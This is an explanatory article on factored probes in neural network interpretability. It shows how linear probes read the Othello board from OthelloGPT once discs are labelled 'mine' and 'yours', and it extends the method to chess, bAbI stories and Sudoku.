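# Factored probes for game boards and entity states in neural networks

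## What is a factored probe, and what does it read?

A factored probe is a tool for finding out what information a neural network holds about a situation with many parts. The situation might be a board game, where each square is empty or holds a disc, or a story in which several people carry objects between rooms. Researchers record the numbers the network computes while it processes the moves or sentences. They train a small classifier on those numbers for each part of the situation, such as each square or object, and combine the answers into a description of the whole. The method belongs to interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they compute their outputs. Much of the work on factored probes concerns a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello.

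### Layers, activations and the residual stream

That network is a transformer, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and individual moves in a model of a game. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table learned during training. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. The vector at a given layer and position in the sequence is called an activation, and every probe takes activations as its input.

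Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at one position can include a weighted mixture of information from others. In the networks discussed here, attention uses only the current and earlier positions, so the activation at move 20 depends only on the first 20 moves. The MLP applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately.

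Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update, and the layer adds that update to what was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write this out as follows, leaving aside a rescaling step:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after that layer's attention has added its output but before the MLP has. This running total is called the residual stream. At any layer it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far, so information from an early layer can still be present many layers later. After the last layer, the network predicts the next token from the vector at the last position alone.

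### Othello and OthelloGPT

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. It starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares, and black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then flips the enclosed discs to that colour. A player with no such move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

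A list of moves is an awkward description of a board because a move can change squares that aren't in the list. Suppose the rows are lettered A to H and the columns numbered 1 to 8, with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black opens on C5, which traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. White replies on C6, which traps the same disc on the diagonal between C6 and E4 and turns it white again. The disc on D5 has now changed colour twice, but the list of moves contains only C5 and C6.

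In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer only on such records. Their model, OthelloGPT, has 8 layers, an activation of 512 numbers at each position, and about 25 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial language model. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are already filled when the game starts. The token vectors start out random, so the network begins with no information that C4 is next to B4. It was trained to predict the next move in 20 million games of legal but otherwise random moves. It was not given the board or the rules, and it was not rewarded for winning.

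On games outside the training data, OthelloGPT's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memory of particular games cannot account for this. Li and colleagues trained another network without any game that opens on C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games, and it still erred only 0.02% of the time. Some of the boards may have been familiar, since different openings can lead to the same position, but the move sequences were new. They also trained a version on about 112,000 human championship games, four fifths of those they had gathered, and its error rate was 5.17%. Below, OthelloGPT means the version trained on random games, which most later work has studied.

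Researchers still use it. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) applied a stricter measure, the total probability that the network gives to all illegal moves, which stays low through most of the game and climbs to 7.1% by move 58. The paper also split legality into three conditions: the square must be empty, the move must enclose a line of the opponent's discs, and it must be that player's turn. Emptiness follows almost directly from the list of moves, since a square is full if it is one of the central four or if its token has already occurred. Enclosure is much harder to determine because it depends on the current colour of each disc along a line, which depends on the history of flips. Representing the disc colours would help a network predict legal moves this well, though it might conceivably rely on shortcuts instead. Researchers used probes to find out whether the network's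 activations contain the colours.

### Training a probe on a frozen network

A probe is a classifier that predicts some property of the input from a network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the approach to 2015 work on the grammatical and semantic properties of word vectors, and stresses that the network and the probe are trained separately. Researchers first train the network on its own task. They then freeze its weights and train the probe on its activations, so the network learns nothing from the probe's task.

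To train a probe on OthelloGPT, researchers run the network on many games and save the activation at one chosen layer after every move. An ordinary program replays the same games and uses the rules to record what each square holds after each move. Gradient descent then adjusts the probe's weights until its predictions from the saved activations fit these records. The researchers usually repeat this for every layer, because a property may be hard to decode in early layers and easy in later ones.

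The simplest kind is a linear probe. For each possible answer it has one weight per number in the activation, multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The answer with the highest total wins. The weights for one answer also form a vector of the same length as the activation, so they mark out a direction in the space of activations, and the total for that answer is large when the activation points that way. A nonlinear probe has at least one hidden layer between the activation and the answer. Li and colleagues used one hidden layer, with the formula

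$$\text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2\,h))$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and softmax turns scores into probabilities.

The hidden layer matters when a property depends on a combination of numbers in the activation. Suppose the right answer is "yes" whenever exactly one of two numbers is positive. No weighted sum of the two separates the yes cases from the no cases, but a hidden layer with a few units can. If a nonlinear probe succeeds where a linear one fails, the network may hold the property in a complicated form, or the probe may be computing the property from simpler ingredients. Accuracy alone does not distinguish the two, so Barez and colleagues recommend the simplest probe that will do. Linear readouts also matter because the network's own attention and MLP parts begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so later layers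 can easily access whatever a linear probe can extract.

Researchers judge a probe by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples it did not train on. A probe with tens of thousands of weights can fit accidents of its training examples, and testing it on new examples reveals this. The way the examples are divided makes some difference. Li and colleagues divided pairs of activations and square labels at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, which can leave neighbouring positions from the same game in both sets. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) divided the data by whole games, using 3.5 million for training (about 100,000 samples turned out to be enough), 512 for deciding when to stop, and 1,000 for the final test.

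A probe's accuracy should be compared with a baseline. A probe that answered "empty" for every square of every board would score about 53%, well above the one third expected from random guessing among three answers. Some of a good probe's accuracy may also come from features of the move list that remain in any network's activations, even if the network is untrained. A high score shows only that the information can be decoded. To show that the network relies on it, researchers have to intervene by deliberately changing the activations and checking the output.

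### One label for the board, or sixty-four

A sequence's world state is the full situation it describes at one moment. In Othello, this is the content of all 64 squares. Each square is a state variable with three possible values, which can be labelled empty, black and white. Nanda and colleagues instead use empty, mine and yours, from the perspective of the player about to move.

The most direct design would be a single classifier with one answer for each possible board. Three values on each of 64 squares give

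$$3^{64} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{30}$$

combinations. A linear probe of this sort on OthelloGPT would need 512 weights for each, or more than $10^{33}$ weights. The rules do exclude many of these boards (the centre squares, for one thing, are never empty), but estimates of the number of legal positions still run as high as $10^{28}$. The 20 million training games contain at most 1.2 billion positions between them. Nearly every board in a new game, once past the opening, would therefore be an answer for which the classifier had never had a single example. More computing power would not help much, because the design has no way to carry over what it learned about D5 on one board to D5 on another.

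A factored probe has a separate readout for each of the 64 squares, and each readout chooses among three values. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) calculate that linear readouts need 64 × 3 = 192 directions of 512 weights each, or 98,304 weights in total. Every position in the training data supplies 64 labels, one per readout, and the first few games give the D5 readout examples of every value D5 can take. The probe can also describe a board that never occurred in its training data, because it only has to combine square values that did.

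In symbols, let $h$ be the activation and $w_{s,c}$ the direction for value $c$ on square $s$. The score for that value is the weighted sum $w_{s,c} \cdot h$, and the softmax turns the three scores for a square into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(c \mid s, h) = \frac{\exp(w_{s,c} \cdot h)}{\exp(w_{s,\text{empty}} \cdot h) + \exp(w_{s,\text{mine}} \cdot h) + \exp(w_{s,\text{yours}} \cdot h)}$$

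If the scores for D5 are 2 for mine, 0.5 for yours and −1 for empty, the probabilities come out at about 79%, 18% and 4%. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true value $y_s$, added up over the squares:

$$L = -\sum_{s=1}^{64} \log p(y_s \mid s, h)$$

D5 contributes 0.24 to the total loss if the disc there is mine and 1.74 if it is yours, in which case training pushes the weights harder. Training averages this loss over many positions. Each term of the sum involves only the three directions for its own square, so minimising the total amounts to training 64 small probes side by side. Nanda and colleagues store theirs as a single array of 512 × 64 × 3 numbers. A factored probe may also link the readouts through shared weights, as long as its output still describes the state one variable at a time.

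### The same approach to a story

Text can also describe a world whose state changes. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced a set of reading exercises, usually called bAbI, built from a small simulated world in which characters move around and handle objects. In one story, John picks up an apple, goes to the office, goes on to the kitchen and puts the apple down. The two middle sentences mention only John, but the apple is in the office after the first and in the kitchen after the second. *Selection-Inference* (2022), a paper on step-by-step reasoning by language models, includes a bAbI story with the same structure. Daniel takes the apple early on and later walks to the bedroom, and a reader needs both sentences to work out that the apple is there. In both stories, the apple's state changes with an event that does not name it, as the state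 of the disc on D5 does.

The simulation tracks where everything is, so it can supply the correct labels, as the replay program does for Othello. A typical exercise has 4 characters, 3 objects and 6 locations. Even if a state records only where each character and object is, a classifier over whole states would need $6^7$ = 279,936 outputs, while a factored probe needs 42, six for each of the seven characters and objects.

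Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, divide such a state into a long list of simple propositions instead of locations. Each proposition, such as "the chest contains the key", is true, false or so far unknown. In their example, a chest holds only a key, so the sentence "You pick up the key" makes it true that the chest is empty, although it does not mention the chest. Their probe reads one proposition at a time while the language model stays frozen, and they test it on texts it was not trained on. An Othello board has the same 64 squares in every game, but each story has its own characters and objects, so a probe has the added difficulty of finding the right one before it can read its state.

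### What factoring takes for granted

A factored probe depends on a good choice of parts. Belinkov points out that whoever builds a probe has to define the properties it predicts, and its output is limited to those properties. A network might hold all the information about a board and still yield poor readings if the researcher's variables do not match the way the network stores it. With OthelloGPT, even the choice between labeling pieces as black or white and labeling them as mine or yours affects the result.

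Separate readings must also lose little compared with a joint one. Multiplying the 64 probabilities together gives the probability that the probe assigns to a complete board:

$$p(\text{board} \mid h) = \prod_{s=1}^{64} p(y_s \mid s, h)$$

A factored probe treats the squares as independent given the activation. In the game they are dependent, since one move can flip a whole row. But if the activation determines the value of every square, knowing the neighbouring squares adds nothing, and the product of the per-square probabilities is as good as any joint classifier. The predictions can become inconsistent when the activation leaves some values uncertain. Suppose that, halfway through the story, the activation fits Daniel being in the bedroom with the apple about as well as Daniel being in the office with it. The readouts for Daniel and the apple each divide their probability between the two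 rooms. Picking the most likely room for each separately can then put Daniel in the bedroom and the apple he is carrying in the office.

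## Why did the Othello board look nonlinear until it was recoded?

In their 2022 study of OthelloGPT, Li and colleagues labelled every square black, white or empty. Under this absolute coding, a disc keeps its label until a player flips it. Linear probes trained on these labels had error rates of 20.4% to 23.1%, depending on the network layer. Probes with one hidden layer did far better, with an error rate that fell from 11.3% after the network's first layer to 1.7% after the seventh.

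The nonlinear probe might have computed the board itself from traces of the move list. Li and colleagues checked this on a copy of the network with random weights. Linear probes on that copy were wrong on 27% to 29% of squares and nonlinear probes on 25% to 26%. The hidden layer hardly helped there, so the nonlinear probe's success on the trained network had to depend on something the network had learned. When the researchers altered the activations until the nonlinear probe's output showed a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match that board. They concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

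This was a problem for the linear representation hypothesis, on which much interpretability research relies. The hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions in activation space, so a weighted sum of activations can read each one. Neel Nanda (2023), in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, recounts that two researchers disagreed about the Othello result. Chris Olah predicted that the probe was computing the colours from simpler features that the network stored linearly, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the 2022 paper, thought the representation really was nonlinear.

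### A neuron that fired on every other move

Nanda leaned towards Olah's view and spent about 20 hours looking for the simpler features in Li and colleagues' trained network. He started from two move lists that shared their first 29 moves and differed in the 30th. C1 was a legal next move after one list but not the other. (Nanda counts columns from 0, so his C0 is C1 here.) He then copied the values of individual neurons, the hidden units of the network's MLPs, from the run where C1 was legal into the run where it was not. Copying just one of them, neuron 1393 in layer 5, restored 75% of the difference in C1's score.

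To see what this neuron responded to, he ran the network on 50 games and picked out the 30 positions, about 1% of the total, where the neuron was most active. Some had a black disc on D2 and a white disc on E3, and others had the reverse. Within a game the neuron fired on alternate moves, but in some games those were black's turns and in others white's. After swapping the colours on every other move, he could see that D2 held an opponent's disc and E3 held a disc of the player about to move. Since C1, D2 and E3 lie on one diagonal, that player could trap the disc on D2 by moving to C1.

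"Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based," Nanda wrote in his notes. To test this, he kept the labels black, white and empty but trained two linear probes on the activations after layer 6, one for positions where black moves next and one for positions where white does. Both were nearly perfect. Their directions were nearly opposite, so the direction that marked a black disc on black's turns marked a white disc on white's turns. Once he swapped its black and white answers, the probe for black's turns also worked on white's turns, though less well in the corners. Nanda left out the first and last five moves of every game, which made his task somewhat easier than the original one.

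### The same activations with new labels

In the paper that followed, Nanda and colleagues used one linear probe for all positions and changed the labels instead, to mine, yours and empty as seen by the player about to move. Lee and colleagues call this an egocentric view of the board. Under this coding, nearly every disc changes its label after every move because the turn passes to the other player. The exceptions are the discs that the move flips, which were "yours" for the player who made the move and are "yours" again for the player who answers it.

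The table shows the percentage of squares that each kind of probe classified correctly at eight points along the residual stream, which Nanda and colleagues number from 0 to 7.

| Point | Linear, absolute | Nonlinear, absolute | Linear, player-relative | Linear, random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 | 37.0 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 | 35.1 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 33.9 |
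| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 34.8 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 | 34.7 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 34.4 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 | 34.5 |

A linear probe trained on absolute labels has an accuracy of about 75% at every layer of the network. Training it on player-relative labels instead raises its accuracy to as much as 99.6%, and it then outperforms the nonlinear probe at every layer.

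The player-relative column probably runs one layer ahead of the absolute ones. At point 0 the vector should contain only the latest move and its place in the sequence. The 62% and 63% for absolute labels fit this, since choosing the most common content of each square at each move number scores 61.8%. But it is hard to see how any probe could get the player-relative 90.9% from so little. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, measured 90.8% after the first layer of a network they had trained themselves. If the player-relative column is shifted by a row, the linear probe still beats the nonlinear one at every layer where both have a figure.

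The scores in the random network's column are odder, because they are well below what a constant answer of "empty" would get. Li and colleagues' linear probes got 71% to 73% on their own random network in 2022, and those figures are the better guide to how much a probe can read from an untrained network.

### Why a weighted sum cannot recover the colour

The whole pattern follows from one multiplication. For a given square, let $m$ be +1 if the disc is mine, −1 if it is yours and 0 if the square is empty. Let $p$ be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Write the absolute colour as $c$, which is +1 for black, −1 for white and 0 for empty. On black's turn my discs are the black ones, so $c = m$. On white's turn my discs are the white ones, so $c = -m$. Both cases fit

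$$c = m \times p$$

Suppose that the network stores $m$ along one direction and $p$ along another. It can easily have $p$, because transformers of this type add a learned vector for each position in the sequence, and in a game without passes the position determines whose turn it is. A linear probe can then form any sum $am + bp$. If black and white are equally often about to move whatever the square holds, and if mine and yours are equally common, then $p$ and $m$ both average zero, and so does their product $c$. The covariance between the probe's sum and the colour is then

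$$E[(am + bp)\,c] = a\,E[m^2 p] + b\,E[m p^2] = a\,E[m^2]\,E[p] + b\,E[m] = 0$$

where $E$ stands for the average over positions, and $p^2$ drops out because it is always 1. No choice of $a$ and $b$ helps. On black's turns a higher $m$ means a blacker square, on white's turns it means a whiter one, and over a whole game the two effects cancel.

Even with zero covariance, a hand-made linear rule can be right in three of the four combinations of owner and turn. It answers "black" when the disc is mine and black is to move, and "white" otherwise. But training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which has a single minimum for a linear probe. When the four combinations are equally common, that minimum is at $a = b = 0$, where the probe gives black and white a probability of one half each. The hand-made rule has a higher loss because it is confidently wrong in the fourth combination.

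A small hidden layer removes the problem. In all six possible cases the colour equals the absolute value of $m + p$, minus 1:

| About to move | Square | $p$ | $m$ | $c = m \times p$ | $m + p$ | $\lvert m + p\rvert - 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine (black) | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Black | yours (white) | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Black | empty | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| White | mine (white) | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
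| White | yours (black) | −1 | −1 | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| White | empty | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Two hidden units are enough to compute an absolute value, since

$$\lvert m + p\rvert = \text{ReLU}(m + p) + \text{ReLU}(-m - p)$$

The sum of the two units is 2 for a black disc, 1 for an empty square and 0 for a white disc, and the probe's output layer can tell these apart with suitable constants. Nanda guessed that the 2022 probe did something similar, combining "I am playing white" with "this square has my colour". Two hidden units would be enough if the network stored $m$ and $p$ cleanly, but in practice Li and colleagues' probes became more accurate as hidden units were added.

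The same equation explains why Nanda's pair of probes worked with the old labels. If every training example comes from black's turns, $p$ is fixed at +1, so $c$ equals $m$ and a linear probe can read it. On white's turns $c$ is $-m$, so the second probe learns the same direction with its sign reversed. Training two probes on absolute labels works for the same reason as training one probe on player-relative labels: the researcher supplies $p$, so the probe doesn't have to compute the product of $p$ and $m$.

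A network could also do this multiplication itself and store the result in an extra direction for each square's colour, which the linear probes of 2022 would then have found. Their failure suggests that OthelloGPT does not keep such a copy. The copy would be of little use, because the legal moves stay the same if every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player. A neuron that tests for "D2 yours and E3 mine" therefore works for both players, while a network that worked in black and white would need one neuron for black's turns and another for white's. Nanda later learned that Haoxing Du had seen the same thing in networks that play Go.

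### Where the 75% comes from

A score of 75% seems high for a probe that cannot read colour. It can still read whether a square is occupied, which does not depend on whose turn it is. A probe that knew this perfectly and guessed every colour would be right on all the empty squares and on half the discs. Li and colleagues put the share of empty squares at about 53%, which leads to an estimate of

$$0.53 + \frac{0.47}{2} \approx 0.76$$

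A count of the discs gives a slightly different answer. In a full-length game the board holds 5 discs after the first move and 63 after the 59th, or 34 on average. That leaves 30 of the 64 squares empty, about 47%, so the 53% may really be the share of occupied squares. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a re-analysis of several well-known probing results, gives a chance level of 46%, which agrees with the count. The estimate then becomes

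$$\frac{30 + 17}{64} \approx 0.73$$

The probes on Li and colleagues' random network scored 71% to 73%, about what occupancy alone would give. The linear absolute probes on trained networks score slightly higher, at about 75% in Nanda and colleagues' results and 77% to 80% in Li and colleagues', so they do recover a little information about colour.

Some of it could come from an imbalance that the derivation left out. The player who has just moved has added one disc and flipped at least one more, so "yours" tends to be more common than "mine". In the equation above, $E[m]$ is then slightly below zero, and the term with $b$ doesn't vanish. A linear probe can use this term to predict that a disc has the colour of the player who has just moved, which will be right somewhat more than half the time.

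### Heads that follow one player

If the network represents pieces as "mine" and "yours", its attention patterns should show signs of this even without a probe. Each layer has eight attention heads that run in parallel, and each head draws on earlier positions in its own pattern. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to the moves of the player about to move, and others that attend only to the opponent's. These heads switch between the odd-numbered and even-numbered moves at every step, whereas a head that tracked black's moves would attend to the same set throughout the game.

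Hazineh and colleagues sorted all the heads in their own eight-layer network by this behaviour. In the first layer, 37.5% attended to the mover's own moves and 25% to the opponent's. These two types made up more than 99% of the heads in the third and fourth layers, but gave way in the last two layers to other patterns, such as heads fixed on the first move of the game. Later heads also attended to fewer past moves. These changes fit the probe results, in which accuracy climbs through the early and middle layers and has almost levelled off by the fifth.

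Hazineh and colleagues closely reproduced the main finding in a network they had trained from scratch, so the effect is not specific to the weights that Li and colleagues released. When the probes used black and white labels, accuracy was between 74.9% and 75.8% at every layer. With mine and yours labels, it rose from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% after the sixth.

They also trained smaller networks, and even one with a single layer and a single head played legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read "mine" and "yours" from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of the larger ones. A one-layer network also had heads that follow one player. When the researchers edited the board in the activations of a network with four layers and a single head, its moves changed to match the edited board, but a one-layer network's moves did not. Apparently, a network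 can form a linear code for the board even when it is too shallow to use it.

*MetaOthello* (2026) describes transformers trained on Othello, on variants with different rules, or on a mixture of these games. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty also worked for every variant, though less well in early layers and in the networks trained on mixtures.

### What "nonlinear" described

The 2022 measurements were sound. Later researchers who tried linear probes with absolute labels also got poor results, and Nanda and colleagues write that their findings do not contradict the earlier ones. But the measurements support a narrower claim than "the board is nonlinear in OthelloGPT", because linearity depends on the labels as well as the network's activations. The relation is nonlinear when the labels are black, white and empty, and linear when the same activations are paired with the labels mine,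 yours and empty.

The accuracy scores alone could not have shown this, because a tangled code and a product of two simple features would produce the same gap between linear and nonlinear probes. Examining a single neuron suggested a different label, which was then tested with a new probe.

A failed linear probe may only mean that the labels were wrong, but a researcher who keeps trying new labels can eventually make a probe succeed without learning anything about Othello. For example, the researcher could pick a random direction in activation space and label a position "high" if its activation passes some threshold along that direction and "low" if not. A linear probe would learn these labels almost perfectly, even on a network with random weights.

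Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose a way to exclude such cases. The probe maps activations to labels, and a second function maps the world to the same labels. Both must come from classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance. The random direction fails because the only way to get from a board to its label is to run the network. The labels "mine" and "yours" pass because they are a simple function of the disc's colour and whose turn it is.

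Player-relative coding also can barely be tuned to fit the data, because it swaps black and white on all 64 squares together, depending only on whose turn it is. If a researcher could decide separately whether to swap the colors for each square at each of 60 move numbers, that would be 3,840 independent choices, and a good score would mean much less.

Keeping the original labels and allowing any probe does not help. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements an algorithm by matching the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. The paper proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the function connecting them may be arbitrarily complex. Researchers therefore have to limit the complexity of the probe or the labels, and preferably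 both.

One of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's further conditions is that an equally simple function should not be able to read the labels directly from the network's input. Relabelling could fail this test if the new labels were just easier to guess. Garg compared the two codings using only a record of who placed each disc, ignoring all flips. This method got 80% of squares right with absolute labels and 81% with player-relative ones, while the accuracy of the linear probe on the network's activations rose from 74% to 99%. The new labels were barely easier to guess, so nearly all of the improvement came from what the network had computed.

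Another condition is that the network should use what the labels describe, and adding the mine and yours directions to OthelloGPT's activations does change its moves in the expected way. There is also evidence that these directions are the only linear code for the board, with no second copy in black and white or any other terms. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports a probe that read 99.4% of squares correctly after layer 5. When the researchers deleted the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new linear probe on what was left, the new probe scored 33%, which they take to be chance. That is the right chance level only if the score gives empty, mine and yours equal weight, since otherwise a probe that always answered "empty" would do better.

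None of these conditions always identifies a single correct description. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes gravity, with a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents squared distance linearly and distance nonlinearly, though both are simple, natural quantities. Newton's law divides by the squared distance, so the rest of the network would probably use the square.

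The rest of the Othello network can be examined in the same way. An MLP neuron begins with a weighted sum of the residual stream, so its input weights can be compared with a probe's directions. When Nanda did this for neuron 1393, the weights matched the directions for C1 empty, D2 yours and E3 mine.

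## Which variables should a state be divided into?

Relabelling Othello discs from black and white to mine and yours changed the values each square could take, but still assumed that the board should be divided into squares. A researcher could instead divide it into lines or regions, and each division changes what the probe is trained to predict. Squares also work well in chess, but a network trained on Sudoku used parts other than cells, even though cells seem an equally natural way to divide the grid.

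### Chess, with thirteen values per square

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on the text of 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Each token was one character of a game record such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the networks learned to predict the next character. The record gives the piece (N stands for a knight) and the square it reaches, but usually not the square it left. Even so, 99.6% of the smaller network's moves and 99.8% of the larger one's were legal. Memorizing whole games does not explain this, because all 100 games in a sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

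Karvonen's probes had one linear readout per square with 13 classes, one for blank and one for each of the six piece types in either colour. That makes 64 × 13 = 832 directions. He trained one set of probes on white's moves and another on black's, as Nanda had done with his first pair of Othello probes. Within each set, labelling pieces by colour is equivalent to labelling them "mine" or "yours".

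When a model reads text one character at a time, researchers must also choose where in the text to read the board. After the "f" in "Nf3", the knight's move is only partly written, so no label is clearly correct. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, that some characters carry little information about the board. Like Karvonen, they read the board at the full stop after each move number, when black's reply is complete and white is about to move.

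The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the 16-layer network and 99.1% in the 8-layer one. Probes on copies with random weights scored about 75%. Even an untrained network can score that high because at least half the squares on a chess board are always empty, and early in a game most pieces still stand where they started. The gap is wider for individual pieces. Because each piece is rare on any given square, Karvonen used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). Every piece type scored at least 0.97 in the trained networks and between 0.47 and 0.69 in the random ones.

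Newer chess work complicates the lesson from Othello about whether to label pieces by colour or relative to the player to move. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer network on 94 million games in a notation that gives both squares of a move, such as "e2e4". They used one set of probes for both players' turns and labelled the colours white and black. Probe accuracy rose from 78% on the input vectors to 95% after layers 6 to 8. Karvonen and colleagues, by contrast, describe white-and-black probes on the earlier chess networks as unsuccessful.

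The 95% is hard to compare with Karvonen's 99.6% because the networks and notations differ, and because Davis and colleagues took activations from the last five tokens of each game, some of which fall mid-move. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) avoids mid-move positions by reading the board only at tokens that end a move.

Pawns may be one reason absolute colour is more useful in chess. Othello's rules treat both colours alike, but in chess a white pawn on e4 advances to e5 and a black one to e3, so a player-relative code saves work only if the board is also turned around. Karvonen and colleagues found a possible example of such a code in Karvonen's 8-layer network. One feature was active for a knight on e2 when black was to move and for a knight on e7 when white was to move. They suggest that it may represent an opponent's knight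 one square from the opponent's back rank, in which case the variable is not tied to a fixed square.

The 13 values might also be better split into two variables, colour and piece type. Davis and colleagues trained separate probes for each and found that the direction for a white knight, for example, was close to the sum of the directions for "white" and "knight". Some resemblance is expected, because every white knight is an example of both a white piece and a knight. Lee and colleagues also point out that squares and colours are distinct concepts in Othello, a distinction that a collection of separate probes does not capture.

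### What the squares leave out

A chess position includes more than the contents of the 64 squares. A player's right to castle depends on whether the king and rook have moved, and an en passant capture is legal only immediately after the opponent's pawn has advanced two squares. Karvonen and colleagues trained linear probes for these and other properties on activations from layer 6 of the 8-layer network. The table gives some of the probes' F1 scores.

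| Property | Trained network | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Player may still castle | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Squares the opponent threatens | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Player is forking major pieces | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| There is a pin on the board | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The castling score means little, because castling has its own distinctive string in the game record and even a random network passes that information on to the probe. The en passant score is more convincing.

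The low score for pins is surprising because a pinned piece cannot move without exposing the king behind it, so a network that almost always plays legal moves has to account for pins somehow. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the network probably does not represent the property linearly. "Is there a pin anywhere?" may also be the wrong question, since it combines many separate possibilities into a single yes or no, and representing which moves each piece has could be enough for the network.

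Player skill is another useful variable, although it isn't part of the position. Strong and weak players choose different moves, so estimating skill helps a network predict human games. Karvonen trained probes to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probes were right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer network and 88.6% on the 8-layer one, compared with about 70% on random networks.

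### Sudoku, by row, column and box

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) studies Sudoku, whose rules apply to groups of cells. A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, and each digit from 1 to 9 must appear exactly once in every row, column and 3 × 3 box. There are 27 of these groups, and each cell belongs to three of them. A digit is a candidate for an empty cell if it does not yet appear in the cell's row, column or box.

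The transformer has 8 layers and activations of 576 numbers. It was trained on solving traces, which are step-by-step records of a program solving 2.7 million puzzles. Each trace lists the clues, a marker that ends them, and then the program's moves. The vocabulary includes 729 placement tokens, one for each digit in each cell. The program first fills every cell that has only one candidate left. It then looks for a digit that has only one possible cell within a row, column or box. If neither rule applies, it picks a cell with the fewest candidates and guesses. Other markers show where each guess starts and where the program backs out of a failed one. The network was graded only on what follows the clues. It completely solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

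The researchers trained three families of linear probes on the activation at the marker that closes the clues.

| Question | Probes | Best score | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81, with nine answers each | about 80% | One cell |
| Could this digit go in this cell? | 729, yes or no | 100% in layers 4 to 6 | All nine digits for a cell |
| Is this digit already in this row, column or box? | 243, yes or no | 100% from the middle layers on | One digit in all 27 groups |

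The two families with perfect scores also had to meet the stricter standards, so the scoring does not explain the gap.

The success of the candidate probes follows from that of the group probes. For one digit and one cell, let $r$, $k$ and $b$ be 1 if the digit is already in the cell's row, column and box, and 0 if not. The digit is a candidate exactly when all three are 0, so the score

$$\tfrac{1}{2} - (r + k + b)$$

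is positive for every candidate and negative for everything else. A linear probe that has access to $r$, $k$ and $b$ needs nothing more.

No such formula exists for the contents of a cell, because the 243 facts do not determine them. Suppose the 7s among the clues are in row 1, column 4; row 2, column 2; and row 4, column 1. If the first moves to column 2 of its row and the second to column 4 of its row, the 7s still occupy rows 1, 2 and 4, columns 1, 2 and 4, and the same three boxes. With the other digits unchanged, all 243 facts are the same for both grids, so even a nonlinear probe given only these facts could not distinguish the grids.

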